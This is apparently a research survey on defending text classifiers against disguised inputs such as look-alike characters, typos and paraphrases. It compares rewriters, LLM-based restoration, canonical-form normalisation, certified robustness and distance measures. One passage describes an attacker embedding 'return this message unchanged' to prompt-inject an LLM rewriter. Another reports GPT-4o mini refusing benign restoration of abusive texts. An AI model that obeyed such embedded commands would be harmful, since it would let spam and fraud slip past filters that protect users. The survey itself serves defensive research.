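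The benefit varied greatly between tasks. The share of failed attacks rose from 18.2% to 73.0% for classifying news articles by topic, but only from 1.1% to 16.1% for inference between two sentences. A likely reason is that many words in an article reveal its topic, while an inference can depend on one word.

ATINTER also gave some protection against attacks it had not seen in training. On SST-2, the share of failed attacks rose from 18.6% to 25.3% for DeepWordBug, which edits characters, but barely changed for BAE, which chooses replacement words with a language model (33.9% to 34.2%). The same rewriter, without further training, protected a RoBERTa classifier about as well as the BERT one. Applied to the news task, it raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks from 18.2% to 30.8%, far less than a rewriter trained on news did. Larger rewriters did better on SST-2, where the average share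 of failures over five attacks was 21.9% with 60 million parameters and 45.9% with three billion.

Other defences clean up the classifier's internal representation of the text rather than the text itself. *DiffuseDef*, described in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), adds random noise to that representation and then removes the noise and the attack's effect together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, use a related method to detect AI-written text. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) removes some components of the representation and reports 30.4% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler. The test conditions may differ from ATINTER's, but the figure suggests rewriting has no clear advantage against synonym attacks.

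### Asking a language model to restore characters

A general-purpose language model can restore disguised text without special training. Cooper and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B a few worked examples in the prompt and tested two methods. In the direct method, the model receives the disguised tweet and replaces the characters that imitate Latin letters. In the fill-in-the-blank method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with a marker such as an underscore. A disguised "apple" might become "a_ _le", and the model then fills in the missing letters.

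The second method doesn't depend on the model having seen a particular look-alike before, but it discards the shape of the character, which is often the best clue. It has no clues left when every letter of a word is a look-alike, as in 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings the researchers collected from real tweets.

They inserted these spellings into an existing collection of tweets and tested on 28,746 of the resulting tweets. They also tested on 700 real disguised tweets that people had restored by hand. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each output and the undisguised tweet, where 1 means identical. The last column gives the F1 scores of four hate-speech classifiers on the real tweets. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most hateful tweets and most of the tweets it flags are hateful.

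| Text | Similarity, artificial disguises | Similarity, real disguises | F1, real disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Llama, fill-in-the-blank | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.31–0.47 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.43–0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fill-in-the-blank | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.49–0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.56–0.69 |
| Restored by people | – | 1 | 0.57–0.71 |

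The 0.96 and 0.91 measure how well the model restored the tweets. They aren't classifier accuracies, because no classifier is used to calculate them. If the similarity compares word counts, a tweet of ten different words with one still disguised scores 0.9 whether that word is "the" or a slur, but the classifier's result depends heavily on which it is.

The F1 scores confirm that higher similarity does not always mean better classification. Llama's fill-in-the-blank method raised similarity on the real tweets from 0.53 to 0.57 but lowered the F1 of three of the four classifiers. Even perfect restoration gives an F1 of at most 0.71, because these classifiers make many mistakes on undisguised tweets. GPT-4o-mini's direct method comes within 0.02 of that ceiling for all four classifiers, which is the strongest evidence in its favour.

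The paper's comparison with rule-based tools is less convincing. The best of them, Unidecode, reached a similarity of 0.78 on the artificial disguises and 0.69 on the real ones. But Unidecode converts letters by sound, so it turns the Cyrillic "р", which looks like a "p", into "r". A confusables table would be a fairer comparison, since most of the disguises use Cyrillic letters. The test also does not measure what the models do to clean text, because the researchers dropped every tweet in which they could not disguise a word.

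### Disguises from real phishing

Lee and colleagues included a look-alike table in their comparison and tested it on disguises that criminals had used. They extracted 26,591 disguised English sentences from 262,258 emails that users had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022, and wrote the correct versions by hand. Most of the disguises replace vowels. For a second test, they used a program to disguise ordinary sentences from the same emails.

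The table below compares five ways of restoring the text, with scores in percent. Word accuracy is the share of words that are correct at their position in the sentence. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both the output and the correct sentence, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Method | Word accuracy, real | Word overlap, real | Word accuracy, artificial |
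|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55.2 | 65.8 | 33.7 |
| Character recognition on images | 65.3 | 72.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 89.7 | 50.3 |
| Spell checker | 89.1 | 87.3 | 71.3 |
| Character BERT | 99.8 | 99.9 | 95.3 |

Character BERT reads single characters instead of tokens and was trained on pairs of disguised and correct sentences from the same dataset. It did much better than GPT-4o mini, although it is far smaller. The two measures give conflicting results for GPT-4o mini and the spell checker. One compares words by position, so if a language model leaves out a word near the start of a sentence, every later word counts as an error, even though the omission might barely affect a classifier. The other measure, word overlap, avoids this problem.

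Character BERT's near-perfect score on real disguises probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. It still scored 97.0% when trained on only 1% of the real sentences, compared with 53.2% when trained on 1% of the artificial ones. Blackmail emails tend to reuse whole sentences, so the test sentences may closely resemble the training sentences. The dataset also contains only Bitcoin scams, and a fake parcel notice would use different words and perhaps different disguises.

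### Paraphrasing every document

A defender could paraphrase every document before classifying it, because an attacker can adjust a text until it gets past a detector but can't control how the paraphraser will rewrite it. Shill and Nandi tested this on detectors of AI-written text. They took 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents from RAID, and used paraphrased versions of the machine-written ones as attacks. They then generated five new paraphrases of each document and scored those instead of the document itself.

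Detection became worse after paraphrasing. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on clean documents and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked ones. The AUROC of the log-probability detector fell from 0.86 to 0.63. The gap between the average Fast-DetectGPT scores of machine-written and human-written documents shrank from 4.80 (4.56 versus −0.24) to 1.18 (−0.50 versus −1.68).

This happens because these detectors look for evidence of who chose the words, and a paraphraser replaces many of them. That can remove the evidence of authorship without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing affects a spam filter less, because a well-paraphrased phishing email still contains a request for a password. Whether a rewriter is safe to use therefore depends on which features of the text the classifier uses. Changing a Cyrillic "а" back to a Latin "a" restores the author's wording, but smoothing out a clumsy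 sentence removes it.

Shill and Nandi also cite an experiment with the opposite result. Rivera Soto and colleagues (2025) trained a model to undo paraphrasing and raised AUROC by 22%. The two results are compatible because this model is meant to recover the original wording, while an ordinary paraphraser moves the text further from it. Some detectors instead treat the amount a rewriter changes as a sign of authorship.

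### Running cost and new errors

Rules run quickly. Bitton and colleagues' normaliser needed about 13 milliseconds per text. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text for ATINTER and its classifier together, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier instead of rewriting the text. The comparison between the two papers is rough because their hardware and texts differ. But a rewriter has to regenerate the whole text token by token, even if nothing needs repair. The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues avoids most of this computation because it is a single small network layer that predicts one word per position.

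Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, require the most computation. In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-Reasoner inspect each text, repair it and explain the changes. This reduced the average success rate of an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo from 37.3% to 24.2% across three short-text tasks, but the researchers consider the method too slow for real-time use on large volumes of text.

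A learned normaliser also makes mistakes that a character table doesn't. Character BERT sometimes restored a disguised "became" as "become" and a disguised "mail" as "mall". These errors are hard to spot because the output is a real word. When look-alike characters filled most of a sentence, GPT-4o mini turned "i will delete everything i've got about you" into "i will let you know about what you", which removes the threat.

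More seriously, a rewriter can change what the classifier is supposed to judge. One film review in the *ExplainableGuard* test called the film touching, complained about its ending and concluded "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner treated "hate" as an attack and changed it to "love". That may well have been right for this review, but the same reasoning would reverse the verdict of someone who praised the actors but hated the film, and the classifier would then label the review positive.

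Language models can also refuse the task. GPT-4o mini responded to about 13% of the sentences in *BitAbuse* with a message such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", because of their content. If the system passes this reply to the classifier, the classifier scores the refusal instead of the blackmail threat. A defender has to detect refusals and classify the original text, or a version cleaned by rules, instead.

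The rewriter gives attackers a second model to target. Gupta and colleagues expect attacks on ATINTER to be difficult because an attacker sees the classifier's scores but not the rewriter's, but they did not test this. If the rewriter is a language model that follows instructions, a spammer can also write "return this message unchanged" into the text it is supposed to repair. The prompt in *ExplainableGuard* instructs the model to look for such embedded commands, though Guan and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to exploit the model's weaknesses could still succeed.

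## What normalisation can guarantee and what it throws away

The rewriters in the previous section have measured success rates, which a new attack can lower. For some perturbations, a short proof shows that a normaliser stops them from changing the classifier's answer. However, the normaliser also erases differences that the classifier could have used.

### Texts that share a canonical form

All texts that a normaliser N maps to the same canonical text form an equivalence class. For example, "paypal" and its disguised spellings belong to one class.

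A normaliser N is idempotent if a second pass changes nothing, meaning N(N(x)) = N(x) for every text x. Pipelines of rules can lack this property. For example, if the confusables lookup runs before accent stripping, the first pass can leave a Cyrillic "е" where the text had "ё", and only a second pass turns it into a Latin "e". After one pass, "ё" and "e" are still in different classes, so an attacker can use "ё" as a disguise. The defender can fix this by repeating the pipeline until the text stops changing, provided that no two rules keep undoing each other's work.

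Now let x be a text and x′ a disguised version with the same canonical form, so N(x) = N(x′). A classifier f that reads only canonical texts then gives

$$f(N(x')) = f(N(x))$$

because it receives the same input both times. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. It also assumes nothing about the attacker, who may know the whole system and query it without limit. Only N and f have to be deterministic, which rules out a language model that picks its words at random.

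A classifier gives the same answer for any two inputs that normalise to the same text, but that answer may be wrong. If it misses the plain version of a phishing mail, it also misses every disguised version that normalises to the same text.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the defender gives the classifier the original text and its distance from the canonical form, because the plain and disguised versions are then different inputs again.

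A deterministic rewriter also sorts texts into classes, but nobody can list the classes, so the defender can't know in advance which typos will leave its output unchanged. The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues is a partial exception because it ignores the order of a word's internal letters. This protects the classifier against reordering of those letters, as long as the system doesn't pass unknown words through unchanged.

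### What merging costs

Suppose 100 incoming texts share one canonical form, and 90 of them are spam and 10 legitimate. The classifier has to give all 100 the same label. If it chooses "spam", it is wrong about 10, and if it chooses "legitimate", it is wrong about 90. No classifier can err on fewer than 10% of them. Across all classes C, the lowest error rate that any classifier of canonical texts can reach is

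$$\sum_{C} P(C)\left(1-\max_{y} P(y\mid C)\right)$$

where P(C) is the share of texts in class C and P(y | C) is the share of those texts with label y. More training data or a larger model can't lower this figure.

A strict false-positive limit makes the choice harder. If the system receives 1,000 legitimate texts, a 1% limit allows 10 false positives, and flagging this class uses all 10. If the filter doesn't flag the class, it lets 90 spam messages through.

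Normalisation rules for look-alike characters seldom merge texts with different meanings. One exception is the Russian word "сор" (litter), whose three letters a confusables table maps to the English "cop". Normalising the input only slightly reduced the performance of the detectors in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, which suggests that such collisions are rare in English.

Normalisation loses more when the spelling itself is evidence. If the 90 spam texts contain Cyrillic letters and the 10 legitimate ones don't, a classifier that reads the original characters could separate them perfectly. Normalisation removes that possibility, and whether this matters depends on how the spammers would react.

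### Normalise-and-predict

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, worked out when this loss is worth accepting. In their model, an attacker can apply a set of permitted transformations in any order and any number of times. Their method, normalise-and-predict, trains the classifier on canonical forms and converts each input to its canonical form before classifying it.

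Wang and colleagues' normaliser merges two items only if the attacker can turn each into the other. They prove that merging such items does not lower the best accuracy a classifier can achieve under attack. Latin and Cyrillic spellings of a word, for example, meet the condition because a spammer can swap the letters in either direction.

In the spam example, if the classifier passes even one spelling of a message, every spammer using another spelling in the class can switch to it. Flagging the other spellings then catches no spam and can only flag legitimate messages. The best policy is therefore to flag or pass the whole class, and a classifier of canonical texts always does one or the other.

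Normalisation gives up only the accuracy that a determined attacker could take away anyway. But many spammers are not that determined. Perturbation-magnitude features are worth using because Cyrillic letters remain useful evidence as long as these spammers keep using them.

Some transformations work in one direction only. A spammer can add harmless sentences to a message but can't delete the offer, which is the point of sending it. "Hello Anna" can grow into a lunch invitation or into a fraud, and a normaliser that merged every text with its extensions would put both in one class. Wang and colleagues leave such transformations to adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging versions of each training example and trains on those. The combined method looks for the classifier f that solves

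$$\min_{f}\ \max_{A}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f, A(N(x)), y\big)$$

Here A is the attack, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse. The attack starts from N(x), so it doesn't have to search through variants that the normaliser removes. If each letter of a ten-letter word has three interchangeable forms, normalisation reduces the word's 59,049 possible spellings to one.

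The experiments used program code and malware, so they support the method for ordinary text only indirectly. In one task, a classifier had to identify which of 204 programmers had written a C++ file, and an attacker rewrote the code without changing what it did, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. The table gives the accuracy of one type of neural network in percent. The attacker in the last column knows about the normaliser but uses only the 35 transformations it covers.

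| Defence | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 21.1 |
| Adversarial training | 76.7 | 30.8 |
| Normalise-and-predict | 78.7 | 71.2 |

With an exact normaliser, the two figures in the last row would be equal. They probably differ because this normaliser is approximate. It applies simplifying rewrites one after another until no more are possible, and two equivalent programs can end up in different final forms. Normalising took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for adversarial training.

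The malware experiment tested normalisation combined with adversarial training. Programs call operating system functions, and an attacker can replace a call with an equivalent one or add calls that do nothing useful. The normaliser merged nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls, and adversarial training handled the added calls. Attacks raised the share of malware that the combined detector missed from 5.0% to 5.5%, compared with a rise from 5.8% to 27.9% with adversarial training alone. The combined detector flagged 11.9% of harmless programs, while an undefended detector flagged 10.0%.

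A text filter could divide the work in the same way, with rules for look-alikes and invisible characters and training examples for added sentences.

### Stability and fidelity

Typos are harder to merge than look-alikes because one misspelling can come from several words. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) designed a normaliser to defend against an attacker who can put one typo into every word of a sentence. They sort the most frequent words into clusters and give each cluster a code, and the classifier reads the codes instead of the words. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent one. A string that is not a typo of any known word gets a general "unknown" code.

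Good clusters balance stability, which means that misspelling a word seldom changes its code, against fidelity, which means that different words keep different codes. Using one code for all words would be perfectly stable but useless, while giving each word its own code would preserve everything but offer little protection.

Jones and colleagues measure stability as

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\, b(w)$$

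where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and b(w) is the number of different codes that an attacker can produce by misspelling it. The maximum is −1, when every word has exactly one reachable code. In that case a sentence and all its permitted misspellings have the same canonical form, and the two-line proof applies.

For fidelity, they represent each word by a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. They represent each cluster by the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. The loss is the squared distance between each word and its cluster, again weighted by frequency. For a cluster of two words this works out as

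$$\text{loss} = \frac{2\,\rho_1\rho_2}{\rho_1+\rho_2}$$

Merging two words that each make up 1% of all text gives a loss of 0.01. Merging one of them with a word a hundred times rarer gives a loss of about 0.0002, one fiftieth as much. As in the 90-to-10 calculation, the classifier learns to treat the shared code like the common word, so it makes mistakes only on the few sentences that contain the rare one.

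The team tested the encodings with a BERT classifier on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Average accuracy under attack was 71.3%, compared with 35.3% for a BERT classifier behind the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues and 12.2% for one trained on misspelt examples. The real gap may be larger, because the two lower figures come from an attack that searches for damaging typos and may miss some. The 71.3% counts a sentence as correct only if the classifier classifies every permitted misspelling of it correctly, which the team could check because each sentence has few possible encodings.

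The corrector did much better in its developers' own tests, where the attacker could make only one or two edits in a whole sentence. The developers say a corrector has low sensitivity when it gives an attacker few different outputs to choose from, which is in effect high stability. Low sensitivity involved the same tradeoff, because replacing unknown words with "a" lowered the corrector's accuracy as well as its sensitivity.

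### Relations without a useful canonical form

Being in the same equivalence class is transitive, so if N(x) = N(y) and N(y) = N(z), then N(x) = N(z). Differing by one edit is not transitive, because "cash" is one edit from "cast" and "cast" is one edit from "cost", but "cash" and "cost" are two edits apart. A normaliser that merges every pair of strings one edit apart therefore has to merge all three.

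No normaliser can remove the effect of every one-character typo and still tell any two texts apart. You can turn any string into any other by deleting its characters one at a time and then typing the new ones. Every step is a single edit, so the normaliser would have to map all strings to the same canonical form.

Robust encodings avoid this collapse by protecting only known words, each against a single typo. Chains can still form through words that share a typo. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". For perfect stability, the normaliser has to give all three words the same code, even though "at" and "about" share no typo. Jones and colleagues prefer to separate the two common words and accept that some typos of the rare word "abet" will change its code.

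Meaning also drifts along a chain of synonyms. "Free" can mean "complimentary", and "complimentary" can mean "flattering", so a normaliser that merged all synonyms would treat "free" and "flattering" as the same word. It could use smaller groups, but then some pairs of synonyms would be split between groups, and an attacker could swap one word for the other.

Resemblance between characters is not strictly transitive either, but chains of similar characters are short. A table that merges "1", "l" and "I" makes a few strings indistinguishable and keeps the rest of the alphabet distinct.

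### Certificates for a limited number of edits

A defender who wants a guarantee against typos can use a certificate instead of a canonical form. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer to a particular text and to every text within r edits of it, where r is the certified radius. Certificates avoid the chaining problem because they don't have to cover every text. The classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a spam message and a legitimate one, and texts close to that point get a radius of zero.

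*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and outputs the most common label. It makes each copy by deleting each word with a fixed probability p, such as 0.9.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining words are the same as they would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. If the winner leads by m, the answer cannot change as long as m is greater than 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r gives the certified radius

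$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 - m/2)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers inserted and deleted words. With p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 5. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6.

The certificate is probabilistic because the system estimates the lead from a sample. In the experiments, it used 1,000 altered copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius, which holds with 95% confidence. The base classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on texts with deleted words. The table shows how the deletion rate affected results for spam emails, which averaged 228 words, and news items, which averaged 38. Accuracy is the percentage of unattacked texts classified correctly.

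| Words deleted | Spam: accuracy | Spam: median radius | News: accuracy | News: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | – | 94.8 | – |
| 80% | 97.8 | 3 words | 93.3 | 2 words |
| 90% | 97.8 | 6 words | 91.7 | 3 words |
| 95% | 97.8 | 10 words | 87.8 | 3 words |
| 99% | 84.2 | 25 words | 25.1 | 0 words |

A classifier can usually recognise a long spam email from a tenth or a twentieth of its words, because the email contains many signs of spam. If each word is deleted with probability 99%, a 38-word news item loses all its words about two times in three, and the classifier can then only guess among four topics.

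*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that uses no randomness and counts single-character edits. It calculates an upper bound G, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much one edit can change the gap between any two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by 2.7 and G is 1, two edits can reduce the lead by at most 2, so they cannot change the answer.

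The method finds G by calculating how much each layer of the network can magnify a change and multiplying the results. This product is usually too large to be useful. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, a normally trained network had a G of 129 and an accuracy of 87.2%, but the researchers could certify none of the sentences. When they rescaled every layer during training to keep G at 1, they could certify 7.2% of the sentences against one edit, but accuracy fell to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the more common label.

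Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and certifies for the given number of edits. The table compares it with accuracy on unattacked text, both in percent.

| Method and texts | Unit of edit | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev, news topics | Character | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| LipsLev, film reviews (IMDB) | Character | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
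| LipsLev, fake news | Character | 95.9 | 88.9 | 76.0 |
| CERT-ED, news topics | Word | 93.3 | at least 43.3 | at least 43.3 |
| CERT-ED, film reviews (IMDB) | Word | 88.3 | at least 38.3 | at least 38.3 |
| CERT-ED, spam | Word | 97.8 | at least 47.8 | at least 47.8 |

The CERT-ED figures are lower bounds derived from the median radius. If the median is two or more, at least half the texts have a certificate for two edits, and subtracting the misclassified share from that half gives the lower bound. The true values are probably a good deal higher, especially for spam, where the median radius in this setting is six.

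A word edit covers more than a character edit because it can change every letter of a word. Adding or removing a space can count as two word edits, because it splits or joins words. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers any single character edit. On news topics, this means CERT-ED certifies at least 43.3% of texts against one character edit, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. CERT-ED is also much more accurate on unattacked text. Part of the difference comes from the models, because LipsLev works only with small convolutional networks, not with transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

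Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested random character deletion on their own small networks. Against one edit, it certified only 4.6% of the news items, but 22.4% of SST-2, compared with 14.6% for LipsLev. This comparison is probably unfair to random deletion, because the networks were trained for LipsLev, while Huang and colleagues train theirs on texts with deletions.

LipsLev certified a news item in about a hundredth of a second, while testing every possible edit took 29 seconds. But exhaustive testing showed that 62.1% of the items were safe against one edit, and LipsLev could certify only 38.8%, so a text without a certificate may still be safe.

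The certified radii are small compared with the number of words attackers change. At its median rate, the synonym attack that Shill and Nandi tested would replace about 48 words in a spam email of average length. The smoothed classifier can still withstand attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. TextFooler reduced the undefended spam filter's accuracy to 36.2% but CERT-ED's only to 95.5%, although the test counted any attack that took more than ten minutes as unsuccessful.

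A larger certified radius is also not always desirable. "I love the movie" and "I hate the movie" differ by one word, so a classifier with a certified radius of one word for either sentence must give both the same label and get one wrong. Huang and colleagues give this dependence on single words as a likely reason smoothing reduced accuracy more on film reviews than on their other datasets.

A system can combine rules and certificates by normalising the text first and certifying the result. An attacker who puts a zero-width space into every word exceeds any of these radii, but a normaliser removes all of these characters. Look-alikes and invisible characters then don't count as edits, and the whole radius is available for typos. The defender has to count edits in the normalised text, where a single inserted character can become several. For example, NFKC turns the joined "ﬁ" into two letters.

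## Measuring the distance between a text and its canonical form

A perturbation-magnitude feature can compare a text with its canonical form by characters, words, short sequences or meaning, and the choice affects which texts look suspicious.

Two short lines serve as examples. The first is "claim your frеe prizе", with a Cyrillic "е" in each of the last two words. The second is the benign "Zoë's café résumé", which a normaliser that strips accents, such as the one in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, turns into "Zoe's cafe resume".

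### Edit distance

Edit distance is also called Levenshtein distance. A program calculates it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of y. If one beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[x_i\neq y_j]\end{cases}$$

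The first line deletes a character and the second inserts one. The third adds 0 if the two characters match and 1 if the program must substitute one for the other. The table shows the calculation for "fre" and "free".

| | (empty) | f | r | e | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom-right cell holds the distance, which is one edit. Two texts of 2,000 characters need a table of four million cells. A defender who only needs distances up to a limit k can skip every cell more than k steps from the diagonal, which avoids most of the computation when texts are close to their canonical forms.

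Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$d(x,y)=\frac{L(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here L is the edit distance and |x| is the number of characters in x. The spam line has 2 edits in 21 characters, or 0.095 per character. The innocent line has 4 edits in 17 characters, or 0.235 per character, so it looks more than twice as heavily altered.

Other papers divide by something else. *LLMTrace* (2025) compares human texts with machine paraphrases and divides by the length of the human text, so a long paraphrase can score above 1. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of character edits by the number of words in the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. Taken literally, this formula gives 0.5 for the spam line and −0.33 for the innocent one. A classifier can learn from any of these versions, but a threshold from one paper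 can't be applied to another paper's scores.

The result also depends on how a file stores accents, even though the text looks the same to a reader. If "Zoë's café résumé" stores its accents as separate characters, it has 21 characters instead of 17, and stripping the accents gives 4/21, or 0.19. A normaliser that only joins accents to their letters makes two edits per accented letter in this version (one substitution and one deletion), which gives 8/21, or 0.38. It makes no edits if the accents are already joined. The defender can avoid the problem by converting x to NFC, the form with joined accents, before measuring the distance.

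### Words, short sequences and embeddings

Word error rate applies the same recurrence to words instead of characters. With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and W words in the canonical text, it is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{W}$$

The Jaccard index compares two sets A and B, here the distinct words of x and of N(x):

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Word-overlap similarity is 1 if two texts use the same words and 0 if they share none. Character n-gram similarity can apply the same formula to sequences of n neighbouring characters instead of words. With n = 3, "prize" contains "pri", "riz" and "ize".

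BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation against a reference. If x has c words and N(x) has r words, it is

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in x that also occur in N(x). The first factor lowers the score if x is shorter than N(x). BLEU works poorly on short texts. The spam line contains only one four-word sequence, which includes both disguised words, so p₄ and the whole score are zero.

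Semantic similarity uses an encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the cosine is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The table gives the results for the two lines. In the last column, n is the number of characters and w the number of words.

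| Measure | Spam line | Innocent line | Computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 2 | 4 | n² |
| Edit distance, normalised | 2/21 = 0.095 | 4/17 = 0.235 | n² |
| Word error rate | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | w² |
| Word Jaccard index | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0/6 = 0.00 | w |
| Three-character similarity | 15/23 = 0.65 | 5/25 = 0.20 | n |
| BLEU | – | – | w |
| Embedding cosine | – | – | two runs of the encoder |

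The innocent line is further from its canonical form by every measure in the table that has a value. None of these formulas depends on whether a changed character was a French accent or a Cyrillic letter in an English word.

The embedding cosine takes by far the most computation. An encoder the size of BERT has about 110 million parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Comparing two 300-token texts therefore takes more than 100 billion operations, while computing their edit distance requires filling a table of about two million cells.

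### Which measure responds to which perturbation

The next table lists five changes to "claim your free prize" and the distance between each changed text and its canonical form. The distances assume a normaliser that removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes, joins spaced-out letters and collapses repeated spaces.

| Change | Edit distance, normalised | Word error rate | Word Jaccard index | Three-character similarity |
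|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look-alike in "free" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Zero-width space between all characters | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "f r e e" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Two spaces after "claim" | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Synonyms or reordered words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Word measures are highly sensitive to a single changed letter because they count the whole word as different. They are even more sensitive to spaces inside words. Three inserted spaces turn "free" into four words, so the word error rate counts one substitution and three deletions. Only the character measures register a double space between words.

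Teja and colleagues' detector uses edit distance to capture small edits, the Jaccard index to capture changes of vocabulary, and the cosine to capture shifts of meaning. They include BLEU and word error rate because these are sensitive to reordering. For example, "free prize claim your" has a word error rate of 1 against "claim your free prize", while the Jaccard index ignores order and stays at 1, its value for identical vocabularies. But the detector compares x with N(x), so unless the normaliser puts the words back in order, both texts have the attacker's order and none of the five measures detects the reordering.

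A Jaccard index on single letters also ignores order, so it would miss typos that swap letters. Bhalerao and colleagues considered using it to compare words and noted that it cannot distinguish anagrams. They also found that 312,790 of the 466,551 words in an English dictionary contain the same set of letters as at least one other word. Sequences of three characters keep enough of the order to avoid most of these collisions.

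No surface measure reflects how much an edit matters. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) compares a model's answers with reconstructions of them. In one of its examples, the character similarity is about 0.93 although "18" has become "81" and the answer is wrong.

### Text length and the number of edits

Two look-alike characters make up 9.5% of the spam line but only 0.1% of a 2,100-character newsletter, where a handful of curly quotation marks would add more to the distance. In a very short text, a single edit can produce a large normalised distance, such as 0.25 for the accent in "café". A defender can give the classifier both the number of edits and the normalised distance, so that it can learn to interpret the same number of edits differently depending on the length of the text.

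The best threshold on normalised distance also varies with the kind of text. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, had GPT-4o edit human texts either lightly or heavily, and looked for the normalised edit distance that best separated the two groups. It was 0.233 for news articles and 0.247 for introductions to scientific papers, but 0.605 for five-sentence stories. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the editor, the values were 0.298, 0.366 and 0.678. Length is a plausible reason, because rephrasing one sentence changes a larger share of a shorter text. The stories also differ in genre, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length. These are distances between an edited text and its known original, but the best threshold on the distance to a canonical form could also depend on the kind of text.

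Adding more small edits keeps increasing the distance long after the edits stop helping the attacker. In Creanga and Dinu's experiment, evasion levelled off at about 60 look-alike characters per text. Going from 60 to 89 increased the edit distance by about half but lowered the detector's average score only from 0.590 to 0.584.

Word error rate grows more slowly because a word counts only once, however many of its letters change. If an attacker replaces each letter with probability q, a word of k letters changes with probability

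$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The chance that a five-letter word contains at least one replaced character is 23% at a replacement rate of 5%, 67% at 20% and 83% at 30%. Word error rate therefore distinguishes well between light disguises but poorly between heavy ones, while edit distance increases steadily throughout.

### Changed meaning or a confused encoder

Like the classifier, an encoder takes tokens as input, so disguising a text can change its vector even when a human reader would understand it as before. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "inspire" misspelt as "inspird", and suggests the tokeniser's sensitivity to such typos as one explanation for BERT's errors. A low cosine similarity between x and N(x) may therefore result from the encoder mishandling the altered tokens rather than from a change in meaning.

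Bhalerao and colleagues measured this effect on single words. They misspelt 500 words from Facebook posts in ways not meant to change their meaning, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the FastText vectors of each word and its misspelling. Swapping neighbouring letters moved the vector by 35% of the average distance between two random words. Inserting spaces moved it by 32% of that distance, hitting a neighbouring key by 23%, and repeating or dropping vowels by 17%.

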